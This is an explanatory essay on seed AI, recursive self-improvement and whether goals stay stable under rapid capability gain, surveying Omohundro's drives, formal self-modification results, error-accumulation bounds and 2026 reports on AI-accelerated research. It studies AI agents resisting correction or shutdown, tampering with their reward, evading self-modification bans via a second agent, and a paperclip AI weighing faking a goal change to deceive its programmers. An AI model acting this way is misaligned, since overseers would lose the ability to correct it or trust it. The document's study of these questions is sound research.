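# Seed AI, recursive self-improvement and the stability of goals under rapid capability gain

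## What seed AI is, and what it means for its goals to be unstable

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to gain most of its ability by improving itself. It starts with just enough skill at programming and at reasoning about its own design to make a somewhat better version, which then makes the next one. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or builds a successor, and the result is better at making the next improvement. That last condition separates it from ordinary learning. A chess program that plays itself a million times gets better at chess, but no better at writing chess programs. A successor is a later version of an AI, or a new AI, that an earlier one helped to make. An improvement cycle is one round of self-modification or successor-building, however long it takes.

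The people who build a seed AI write only its first version. The goals they give it have to carry over into every later version, and the builders may understand little of how those versions are designed. It therefore matters whether rapid self-improvement makes a system's goals less stable, whether a system that learns fast is better able to understand what people value, and whether understanding those values leads the system to adopt them.

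### Origins of the idea

The argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

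Getting from "could design a better machine" to "explosion" requires an assumption about returns. If each machine is 10 percent better than the one before, ability doubles in a little over seven generations and keeps doubling. If the gain halves each time (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), ability levels off about 21 percent above where it began. Which case is closer to the truth is still disputed. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* takes a middle position: the returns at any one level, such as hardware, learning or the master algorithm, fall off logarithmically, but gains at some thirty sublevels could multiply one another. Good's argument is also only about ability, except for the condition about docility, which touches on what the better machines would be trying to do.

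Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, coined the term "seed AI" and made its goals a central question. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took as his default scenario a single seed AI that improves itself until it is superintelligent. By "Friendly AI" he meant AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it advances past the human level. He asked engineers to plan for a hard case, which he also thought the most likely, in which the AI rises to superintelligence within weeks or hours, with no human input during the changes. He compared this to a bridge builder planning for more and heavier trucks than anyone expects. Friendliness would have to survive drastic changes in the system's intelligence, world-view, cognitive architecture and philosophy.

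Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems that are still useful to keep separate. Content is getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is making it able to learn what is right, and structure is getting it to want to learn what is right. He thought acquisition was probably the hardest in absolute terms, but that only structure was unique to Friendly AI, since anyone building a highly intelligent machine has to solve the general problem of learning.

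A later paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), explains why a seed could start small by contrasting AI with the human brain. Evolution has no foresight, so it built up many complex special-purpose systems before general intelligence appeared. A human designer can plan ahead and begin with a crude but complete set of parts that already work together. Once such a system has any intelligence, that intelligence becomes a tool for building more. Yudkowsky warned that "primitive" does not mean simple, and that even a seed would need a great deal of machinery.

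At the leading AI companies of 2026, large language models write code and run experiments, and people use the results to train the next model. This is not quite a program improving itself, and Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is in such an arrangement. The question has some importance for the stability of goals. A program that edits its own source code could, in principle, copy the part that holds its goal unchanged, whereas a laboratory that trains a new model has to instil the goals again through training and check whether it succeeded.

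### Three meanings of "fast"

Arguments about rapid self-improvement often run together several kinds of speed.

A system can be fast in that it learns from few examples. A diagnostic AI might recognise a rare disease after three case reports where an older system needed three thousand. Such a system may never modify itself. This kind of speed matters mostly for value learning, in which a system uses evidence to build a model of what people value and acts on that model, instead of having the values written in. A system that can learn what a patient cares about from a few conversations learns more from the same amount of evidence.

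A system can also gain a lot in each improvement cycle, for example by doubling its ability instead of adding one percent. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes revolutionary from evolutionary self-improvement and predicts that an AI will prefer the evolutionary kind. A revolutionary step changes much of the system around a goal at once.

The cycles can also come quickly, many in a month, even if each one adds little. This mainly affects the people watching, who can't examine a new version as thoroughly in one night as they could in half a year.

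The rate of capability gain is how much ability a system gains per unit of calendar time, and it depends on both the gain per cycle and the frequency of cycles. If each cycle multiplies ability by *g* and there are *n* cycles in a year, ability grows that year by a factor of *g* to the power *n*. Twelve monthly cycles that each add 6 percent produce about the same yearly growth as one annual cycle that doubles ability, but the system's goals face twelve small chances of damage in the first case and one large chance in the second.

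### How far self-improvement has come by late 2026

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

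Anthropic's tests of research skill are more relevant to recursion, and the results are uneven. In a recurring test of how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Results were more mixed when models had to decide what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models to propose a better step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's own move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI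 that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June that it had not yet reached that point.

The nearest thing to an outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, which evaluates frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models now gain ability about twice as fast as they used to, at least on clearly specified tasks. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot rework these estimates, because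 Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People have interpreted this differently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the study, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks cover problems whose answers a computer can check, which are the problems companies now train their models on hardest. He points to an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents handled the engineering well enough but did badly at choosing hypotheses and noticing that an approach had failed. The doubling could still be real, but his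 objection limits what one can infer from it about work that is harder to check, especially working out what people value.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report (2026)*, from October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and adds that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. At the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can probably be true. In that account of his remarks, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much looser standard than Anthropic's. Such help can matter a good deal to each model without yet making the whole pipeline faster.

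### Four ways for a goal to be unstable

All of these figures measure ability. For goals, "unstable" can mean at least four things, which a single example can illustrate. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to keep its patients healthy and lets it improve itself every night. The AI has a utility function, a rule that ranks an agent's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome or history. At the start, futures in which patients do well get the high numbers.

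**The goal is replaced.** One night's redesign speeds up planning by replacing the goal of patient health with the hospital's monthly quality score. The next morning, the AI begins discharging dying patients early, because deaths at home do not count toward the score. The AI has a clear goal both before and after the redesign, and an investigator could find the date the goal changed.

**The goal drifts a little each cycle.** The first version gives equal weight to longer life and to freedom from pain. Each night's changes shift half a percentage point of weight toward longer life, too little for anyone comparing Monday's version with Tuesday's to notice. After sixty nights the balance is 80 to 20, and the AI is prolonging lives that the patients find unbearable. This example assumes that every shift goes the same way. Random shifts would partly cancel, so the outcome depends heavily on how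 small errors accumulate. Goal drift broadly means any change over time or across cycles in what a system pursues, but most people use the term for this gradual kind.

**The goal's wording stays the same but its meaning shifts.** The instruction is still to keep patients healthy, and an engineer who compared the written goal in an early and a later version of the system would find no difference. But the early version takes "healthy" to mean what medical records track, such as normal blood pressure and no infection. The later version models the body cell by cell and can do things that nobody at the hospital had considered, such as holding a patient in a permanent coma with every organ in perfect order. The early version's concept of health was too coarse to determine whether that patient is healthy, so the later version has to decide somehow.

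**Incoherence** is behaviour that varies from one occasion to the next in ways that no single goal explains. For example, given the same patient and the same facts, an AI might prefer surgery to drugs on Monday, drugs to waiting on Tuesday, and waiting to surgery on Wednesday. No utility function can describe these preferences together, because surgery would need a higher utility than itself. Yudkowsky considered an AI that always picks the first option in alphabetical order, and expected its actions to cancel one another out. He thought such incoherence in a self-modifying AI would rapidly destroy the mind, if it did not simply end in error messages. He based this prediction on theory, long before there were systems to test it on.

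These failures may look the same to the hospital, since patients do worse in each, but the remedies differ. Restoring last week's version undoes a replacement but does little about a shift in meaning, because the restored system will face the same question once it has learned the same biology.

A stable goal can be a bad one. If the hospital had asked for a high quality score from the beginning, a perfectly stable AI would keep discharging dying patients for as long as it ran. So it helps to ask four questions separately, because a yes to one doesn't settle the others: does the agent want to keep its goals, can it keep them, will the goals keep their meaning as its understanding grows, and were they right to begin with?

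### Two opposed theses

On one view, rapid capability gain amplifies instability. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Every improvement cycle changes the machinery that holds a goal or interprets it, and no method of making such changes is exact.
2. A successor takes the goal as it finds it, errors included, and uses that goal as its standard when it makes the next version.
3. Faster gain means more cycles, or larger changes in each, within the time that people have for inspection. More errors therefore pass unnoticed.
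4. A more capable system does more in the world with whatever error it has inherited.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a version of this as one possible future. It warns that the rare misalignment of today's models (when they pursue something other than what their developers intended) "could compound as the models build their successors". The failures would grow more frequent and less well understood until people lost control. The same passage also describes the opposite possibility, in which models are aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have not.

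That more hopeful outcome is close to the second thesis, that greater capability makes goals steadier.

1. An agent judges a proposed change to itself by the goals it has now, so it usually has a reason to reject changes that would make its later versions pursue something else. This tendency is goal preservation.
2. The more capable the agent, the better it can predict what a change will do to its goals, test the result, and repair any damage.
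3. The more capable the agent, the better it can also work out what the people who gave it a goal meant by it, and so correct its own misreadings.

Yudkowsky stated the third premise as a conditional in 2001. He wrote that the more intelligent the AI is, the more intelligence one can assume will go into acquiring Friendliness, "if the AI wants to acquire Friendliness".

Both sides can accept that self-modification puts a system's goal at some risk. They disagree about how much a single improvement cycle disturbs the goal, and whether that disturbance shrinks as the system becomes more capable.

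## Why a self-modifying agent would want to keep its goals

The thesis that goals become steadier as capability grows starts from the claim that an agent that can rewrite itself usually has a reason to leave its goals alone. The argument for this claim is short and sounds convincing on first reading. Several researchers have since formalized it mathematically, and their proofs clarify which kinds of agent it covers.

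### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He thought almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification. They would also try to improve themselves, avoid destruction and acquire resources.

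*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, uses the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. Its argument has the following steps.

1. The robot predicts what its possible actions will lead to, and picks the one that best serves its goal.
2. Changing its own software is one of those actions. It matters more than most, because it affects everything the robot does afterwards.
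3. While the robot is considering a change, it still has its present goal, so it judges the change by that goal.
4. A later version with a different goal would work toward the different goal, and would usually achieve less of the present one.
5. So the robot avoids changes to its goal, unless some other benefit makes up for the loss.

He also imagined an agent that loves books until a random mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. By the standard of the original goal, this is worse than switching the agent off, because the new version destroys what the old one valued. The argument does not require the agent to be attached to its goals, since keeping them is useful for achieving them.

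The same reasoning gives the robot a motive to improve, since a better algorithm would help it play chess for as long as it runs. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to change themselves often but carefully. They would first study their own workings and write their goals down explicitly, so that the goals stay clear to later versions, which will also modify themselves. He thought it hopeless to forbid a capable system to modify itself, because it would look for a way around the prohibition, perhaps by building a second agent to run the improved code.

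The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this tendency "goal-content integrity" and limited it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent will drop a subgoal whenever it learns of a better way to achieve its final goals. Bostrom considered goal-content integrity in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a software agent that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any one copy as long as something keeps pursuing its goal.

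### Two early proofs

A few years before Omohundro's paper, Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had designed a self-improving program with this kind of caution built in. Part of the program acts in the world, and another part searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its utility function. It looks for a replacement program together with a proof of one particular statement:

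utility of switching to the replacement now > utility of keeping the current code and searching on

The machine switches to a rewrite only after proving that switching now has higher expected utility than waiting, counting every better replacement it might still find. Schmidhuber could therefore show that, given the axioms, an accepted rewrite is the best available choice and not a small improvement that blocks a larger one. A rewrite can alter any of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function. But the machine can adopt a new utility function only after proving that the change is better according to the old one.

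Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a machine this cautious has to pass up improvements whose value it can't prove, even if it has unlimited computing power. A machine with limited time has to pass up many more. Proofs about a successor stronger than the machine itself raise further difficulties.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, left out the search for proofs and considered an ideal agent that calculates expected utility exactly. At each step the agent chooses an action and the policy it will follow next, where a policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to what it does. Hibbard proved that the best policy always chooses itself as its successor. If the agent could do strictly better by switching to another policy after some history, that other policy would have to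 do strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But the best policy, by definition, already picks the best combination of action and successor after every observation, so no other policy can do better.

The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent switches policy only for a strict gain. An agent that was indifferent between keeping its goal and losing it would keep it only because of this last assumption, Hibbard's stipulation that ties go to the existing policy.

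### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) dropped the rule about ties. They also found that the conclusion depends on how an agent values the future, which the informal argument had left vague.

Their model extends the standard model of an agent. At each time step the agent acts, the environment responds with a percept (whatever the agent then observes), and a utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these scores, discounted by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. Everitt and his colleagues add a second part to every action. The first part affects the world, for example by moving a knight, and the second selects what the agent will be at the next step. It does this by naming either the agent's next policy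 or its next utility function, which the later agent then serves as well as it can. They deliberately overstated the agent's power by letting it make any modification at any time. If such an agent leaves its goals intact, one with less power to modify itself has fewer opportunities to damage them.

Once an agent can change itself, "the expected utility of the future" becomes ambiguous. The agent could score the future with the utility function it has now or with the one it will have then. It could also assume that its present policy will choose its later actions, or that the modified policy will. In the table, *u*ₜ is the present utility function and *u*ₜ₊₁ is the one that the action installs. *V* is the value of everything that follows, and the policy in brackets is the one the agent expects to choose its later actions. *E* is the expected value.

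| Agent | Value it gives an action | Which utility function scores the future | Attitude to changing its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | *E*[*u*ₜ₊₁ + γ*V*(π)] | The one it will have then | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | *E*[*u*ₜ + γ*V*(π)] | The one it has now | Indifferent |
| Realistic | *E*[*u*ₜ + γ*V*(πₜ₊₁)] | The one it has now | Avoids harmful changes |

The paper illustrates the difference with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on whether its moves are legal and who wins, and its utility is that reward. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

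Some invented numbers illustrate how each agent would decide. Let γ be 0.9, so a steady score of *c* at every step is worth 10*c* in total. Suppose good play earns an average of 0.6 per step, for a total of 6. After the command, the later agent scores 1 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer a good move to a bad one. Suppose its careless play earns an average reward of 0.1.

The hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility function it will have then. The command is worth 10 to it and honest play is worth 6, so it types the command. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, so it values both options at 6 and could type the command by accident. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that it would play carelessly after typing the command. The command is therefore worth only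 1 to it, and it keeps playing chess.

Everitt and colleagues proved all three results in general. For the hedonistic agent, always setting its utility to 1 is an optimal policy, because this gives the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its score and may be hard to stop. Or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down, and Everitt and colleagues don't say which outcome to expect. For the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent have the same value, so it may damage itself even though it has no motive to.

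A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will adopt only policies whose actions are just as good by its original utility function. The proof goes step by step through time. Suppose the agent is considering a successor that would act badly after even one possible percept. Because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, choosing that successor would yield a lower expected total utility than keeping the old policy, so an optimal agent never chooses it. The result holds for every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which, as Everitt and his colleagues point out, is also true of ignorant agents.

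The realistic agent can still change itself in harmless ways, such as making its code faster. It may also adopt a successor that would behave badly in situations that will never arise. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. Because the agent's utility function is the reward, and tampering raises the reward, the agent would fully preserve its goal even though it no longer played chess.

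### Whether the premises hold for trained networks

An agent has a motive to keep its goals only if it can foresee what a change will do, judges the result by its present goals, and has a goal distinct enough from the rest of the agent to survive a redesign. The neural networks that AI companies train today do not necessarily meet any of these conditions.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) disputes the premise about foresight. A chess program searches through board positions, and its goal has no meaning outside them. With more computing power it looks further ahead, but its search never includes the off switch, because the off switch isn't a chess position. This seems right about ordinary chess programs, but it doesn't apply to the player in Everitt's example, whose possible actions are strings of text, one of which rewrites its utility function.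 It also doesn't apply to the language models that write most of Anthropic's code, since the files they work on can include the ones that train the next model.

An agent that can modify itself may still be unable to predict the effects, however. Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent already knows what each modification will do, and called relaxing that assumption an important next step. Training a neural network gradually adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, and developers mostly find out how this has changed a model's aims by testing it afterwards. A model that helps to design the training is in much the same position. In ordinary training, moreover, an algorithm adjusts the weights according to how the outputs scored, and the network does not choose the changes on the basis of its present goals. Omohundro's argument applies only to the extent that a model influences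 its own training or its successor's, for instance by choosing the data or writing the tests.

The premise that agents judge a change by their present goals excludes a large class of systems. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets aside reinforcement learners whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, since they may hijack the reward instead of earning it. Omohundro made a similar distinction. If the chess robot's utility function is the number in an internal register that counts wins, it can simply increase the number, but if the function refers to games actually won, changing the register achieves nothing. Companies train language models partly by reward, but the training method alone does not reveal whether a model would value the future by the reward it would receive or by what would actually happen in the world. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network,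 and the resulting network may have a goal that merely went along with reward in training.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can abandon a goal without acting irrationally. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so there is no moment at which the agent fails to meet this requirement. The three authors don't deny that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely. If they are right, rationality does not require every agent to preserve its goals. It is still fair to predict that an agent like the realistic one will do so, because it chooses each action by its expected effect on its present goal and would count abandoning that goal as an action with bad effects. This prediction also depends on the agent caring about the future. As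 γ approaches zero, the chess player in the example loses less and less by typing the command, and a system that cares only about its next output has almost no reason to protect its goals.

The premise that a goal can be separated from the rest of the agent is the hardest to apply to a trained network. In the Everitt model, the utility function is an object that the agent can keep while it changes other things. Omohundro said his argument also covered neural networks, though he allowed that the first systems' goals might be implicit in a complicated algorithm. He expected these systems to make their goals explicit as utility functions, because a system with circular preferences, like the hospital AI's among surgery, drugs and waiting, can waste its resources or let others exploit it. Bostrom thought this pressure was weaker than it looks, because an agent that does not expect to meet anyone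 clever enough to exploit it loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of removing them.

Defining a network's goal as whatever its behaviour maximises guarantees that it has a goal, but doesn't avoid the problem. Everitt and colleagues note that, in the standard model without self-modification, any policy is optimal for the utility function that assigns maximum utility when the latest action is the one the policy recommends. This definition makes the goal identical to the behaviour, so any change in behaviour would count as a change of goal, and an agent that preserved its goal could never improve. The argument works only if the goal can stay the same while skills change, and nobody knows how to find a part of a language model that holds its goals and nothing else.

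*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) goes further and claims that language models take their objectives from the latest prompt. This is too strong, since training also leaves tendencies that persist across conversations, such as declining certain requests. But the claim does point to an ambiguity, because a model asked to improve its successor has both the task in its prompt and the tendencies it acquired in training, and the argument for goal preservation does not settle which it would protect.

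*AI prediction case study 5* examines Omohundro's paper as a forecast. It distinguishes the claim that a generic AI design could end up with these drives from the stronger claim that it very likely would, and finds strong evidence in the paper for the weaker claim. This still seems about right for trained networks. Nothing prevents training from producing something close to a realistic agent, and systems that plan over long periods have more use for the relevant kind of foresight. But the theorems do not show how likely training is to produce such an agent, because they start with one that already has the required structure.

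### When an agent would change its goals

Even an agent that satisfies every premise will sometimes have a reason to change its goals. Omohundro allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function is physically stored. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment at which the stored function has the value zero. The agent might delete part of the function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never be used. Or it might add a term that values revenge and show this to a rival to deter an attack.

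Bostrom widened the last of these exceptions. Partners may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust, so it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. Other people may prefer that it have different goals, and it may gain by satisfying that preference. Or it may already want to become a certain kind of agent, such as one motivated by compassion. Bostrom compares this to the way people let their own values change. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to come to love the child for its own sake, without feeling that love yet.

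*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a case in which others can read an agent's goals. An AI cares only about making paperclips, and its programmers are growing nervous about it. It could promise to look after them, but both sides know it would break the promise once it was safe from being switched off. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. Suppose the unmodified AI would make a million paperclips if it survived but has only a one in ten chance of surviving, so it can expect to make 100,000. If the change halves its output but guarantees its survival, it can expect to make 500,000, so the change serves its original goal.

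Miller and colleagues argue that the AI's best behaviour includes changing its goal, not just acting as the new goal requires, because others are responding to the goal itself. This holds only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. If the AI could reliably fake the change, it would prefer to. In the story, it considers merely pretending to change, but concludes that the programmers would probably catch it.

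None of this contradicts the theorems, because their assumptions exclude such cases. Hibbard assumed that the environment cannot read the agent's program, and Everitt and his colleagues assumed that what the agent observes does not depend on how it has modified itself. Both assumptions fail when a customer, a regulator or a rival can inspect an agent's goals and act on what they find.

The paperclip maker later gives a third of the weight to humanity as a whole, and then adds a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail. After a long period of competition with other AIs, paperclips make up only a small percentage of what it values. Each change served the goals it had at the time, so an agent can follow Omohundro's reasoning faithfully and still end up with very different goals. Miller and colleagues expect much less of this from an AI far more powerful than anything around it, since it has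 no one to reassure.

Designers can also try to build in an exception by making the agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction from its developers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a mathematical method for turning any goal of a certain basic kind into a corrigible one. In its setting, the agent can take an action in a form that either refuses or accepts an update to its goal. Under a stated condition, the transformed goal has an optimal policy that moves all the probability from refusing to accepting and otherwise acts as before. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) draws a different approach from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is to leave the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent that might have misunderstood its instructions has much less reason to resist a correction. According to the same paper, it is still an open question whether this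 would last through long, important tasks with little supervision.

### A motive to keep good goals and bad ones

The argument applies whatever the goal is. If the hospital's AI started out wanting a high quality score, it has as much reason to protect that goal as it would have had to protect a concern for its patients. When the engineers try to correct the mistake, a realistic agent will count the correction as a loss. Everitt and colleagues identify this problem with realistic agents and a related one with value learning. If designers give an AI a rough utility function and plan to replace it with better ones as the AI learns what people want, every replacement is a loss by the standard of the rough version, so the AI has a motive to stop learning. To avoid this, the designers would have to make learning part of the goal, for example by having the AI aim from the start at whatever the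 evidence shows people value. It could then revise its view of what people value without changing its goal. Its motive to preserve the goal would protect the learning, provided the designers had correctly specified what should count as evidence.

Wanting to keep a goal also does not make an agent able to keep it. Hibbard ended his paper by warning that an agent may make a mistake, or fail to stop others from corrupting its implementation. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes the utility function as the "most precious part" of a system and predicts that systems will store their data redundantly, with error detection, in several places. These precautions would work well for a goal stored as a file, because they can detect a change of even a single bit. They can't show whether a redesigned planner still serves that goal. With a neural network there may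 be no such file to compare, so the agent has to judge a successor largely by how it behaves in tests. It will approve a successor that goes wrong only in a situation the tests leave out.

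## How small errors accumulate over many improvement cycles

A system that improves itself a hundred times has a hundred chances to approve a slightly faulty successor. Everitt and colleagues' theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goals does not cover such mistakes, because it assumes that the agent always takes the best available action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that whether a nearly perfect agent is nearly as safe depends on what the agent gets wrong.

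### Errors that grow and errors that don't

The model is the one from the previous section, in which an agent picks both an action and its own next policy at every step. The agent has only one flaw at a time. If its utility function differs slightly from the one people would want it to have, its beliefs about what will happen next are slightly off, or it discounts the future too heavily, it loses some value, but the loss doesn't grow over time. If it instead chooses actions or new policies slightly worse than the best ones, its performance can decline exponentially until it can't get any worse.

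The exact result concerns an agent whose choice at the first step falls short of the best possible one by at most ε (epsilon) in expected total utility. Its expected loss at a later step *t* is then at most

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1−γ))

Here *t* is the step number, counting from 1, and γ is the discount factor, as before. The loss at step *t* is the value, measured at that step, that the agent could regain by returning to its original policy. The second term is a ceiling on this loss, because the agent can't lose more than the value of a perfect score at every step from *t* on.

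From the agent's viewpoint at step 1, a loss of size δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1)δ. The agent's total shortfall from that viewpoint is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1) but no larger.

If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the bound starts at 0.01, grows tenfold about every 22 steps, and reaches its ceiling of 10 at about step 67. If γ is 0.99, the agent cares more about the distant future and the bound grows more slowly, reaching its ceiling of 100 at about step 918.

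A single bad modification can produce the growing loss that the bound allows, without many small mistakes piling up. For example, an agent that could have a perfect score forever might install, at step 1, a policy that works perfectly until step 66 and scores nothing afterwards. With γ at 0.9, the loss from this collapse as judged from step 1 is 10 × 0.9^66, or a little under 0.01, so the agent may accept it. The loss then rises from 0.01 to 10 only because the collapse is getting closer, and it follows the bound almost exactly. The theorem therefore mainly shows that an assurance about the first version of an agent stops holding over time, and it shows less about how errors combine from one version to the next.

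An agent that stayed within ε of the best choice at every step would never lose more than ε. But a self-modifying agent can replace the policy that met this standard with one that doesn't. An outside check could reset the bound on its loss to ε if it established at some later step that the agent was again within ε of the best choice. With γ at 0.9 and such a check every ten steps, the bound would never rise above about 0.026. With a check every thirty steps, it would reach about 0.21.

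An error in the utility function, by contrast, does not accumulate. Let ε now be the largest error in the score that the agent gives to any single step. Tětek and colleagues proved that an otherwise perfect agent then loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), whatever the step. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate one option by ε and underrate a better one by ε. For an ε of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.2 when γ is 0.9 and 2 when γ is 0.99, which in both cases is 2 percent of the ceiling. The loss doesn't grow because this agent still satisfies the conditions for goal preservation, so it keeps its slightly wrong goal unchanged.

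A constant loss can still be large. For an error in belief, the loss is at most 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)), where ε is the largest error in the probability that the agent gives to any next event. An error of one percentage point gives a bound of about 1.7 out of 10 when γ is 0.9, but 99.5 out of 100 when γ is 0.99. The worst-case loss is at least half the bound. An agent that overlooks a 1 percent chance of catastrophe at each step will probably meet one within a hundred steps, even though its understanding never gets worse.

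All of these are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assumed that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody outside corrects it, and they stress that an actual agent need not do this badly. But the exponential bound holds only on average over what the agent might observe, so the outcome after one unlikely observation can be far worse. Every real system sometimes makes suboptimal choices, so none can rely on the original theorem alone. The growth matters only to people who care about the distant future more than the agent does. Such a difference could easily arise, since designers may make the agent discount the future just to keep the calculations manageable.

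### When drift stays bounded

How errors combine across cycles is easier to see in a simple model, which is only an illustration and not a published result. Let fidelity be 1 when a system's goal is exactly the goal it started with, and suppose that cycle *k* loses a share *e*ₖ of whatever fidelity remains. After *n* cycles, what remains is the product

(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₙ)

If every cycle loses 5 percent of the remaining fidelity, about 8 percent of the original is left after 50 cycles. If the first cycle loses 5 percent and each later cycle loses half the percentage of the one before, about 90 percent remains, however many cycles follow. As long as no single cycle destroys everything, the remaining fidelity stays above some positive level if the percentage losses have a finite sum, and falls toward zero if they don't.

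If greater capability steadies a system's goals, the loss of fidelity should shrink from cycle to cycle, but it has to shrink fast enough for any fidelity to last. Suppose cycle *k* loses 5/*k* percent of the remaining fidelity. The losses approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so fidelity eventually disappears. This can take a very long time. About 80 percent remains after 50 cycles and almost half after a million, so for any realistic number of cycles, the total loss so far matters more than the eventual outcome. There is a little evidence that losses shrink. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measured drift that rose early and levelled off by the third to fifth cycle.

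The model also assumes that every loss is permanent. If a single weight in a goal shifts by one percentage point per cycle in a random direction, after 50 cycles it will typically be about 7 points from where it started, compared with 50 points if every shift goes the same way. So systematic errors are much more dangerous than random ones of the same size.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile, but such proofs are rarely possible for neural networks. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test that compares each candidate with the current version on fresh data. Any such test will sometimes approve a change that brings no improvement. If each test has a 5 percent chance of approving a worthless change, a system that tests 50 of them independently has about a 92 percent chance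 of accepting at least one. Engineers can use this arithmetic to limit such mistakes.

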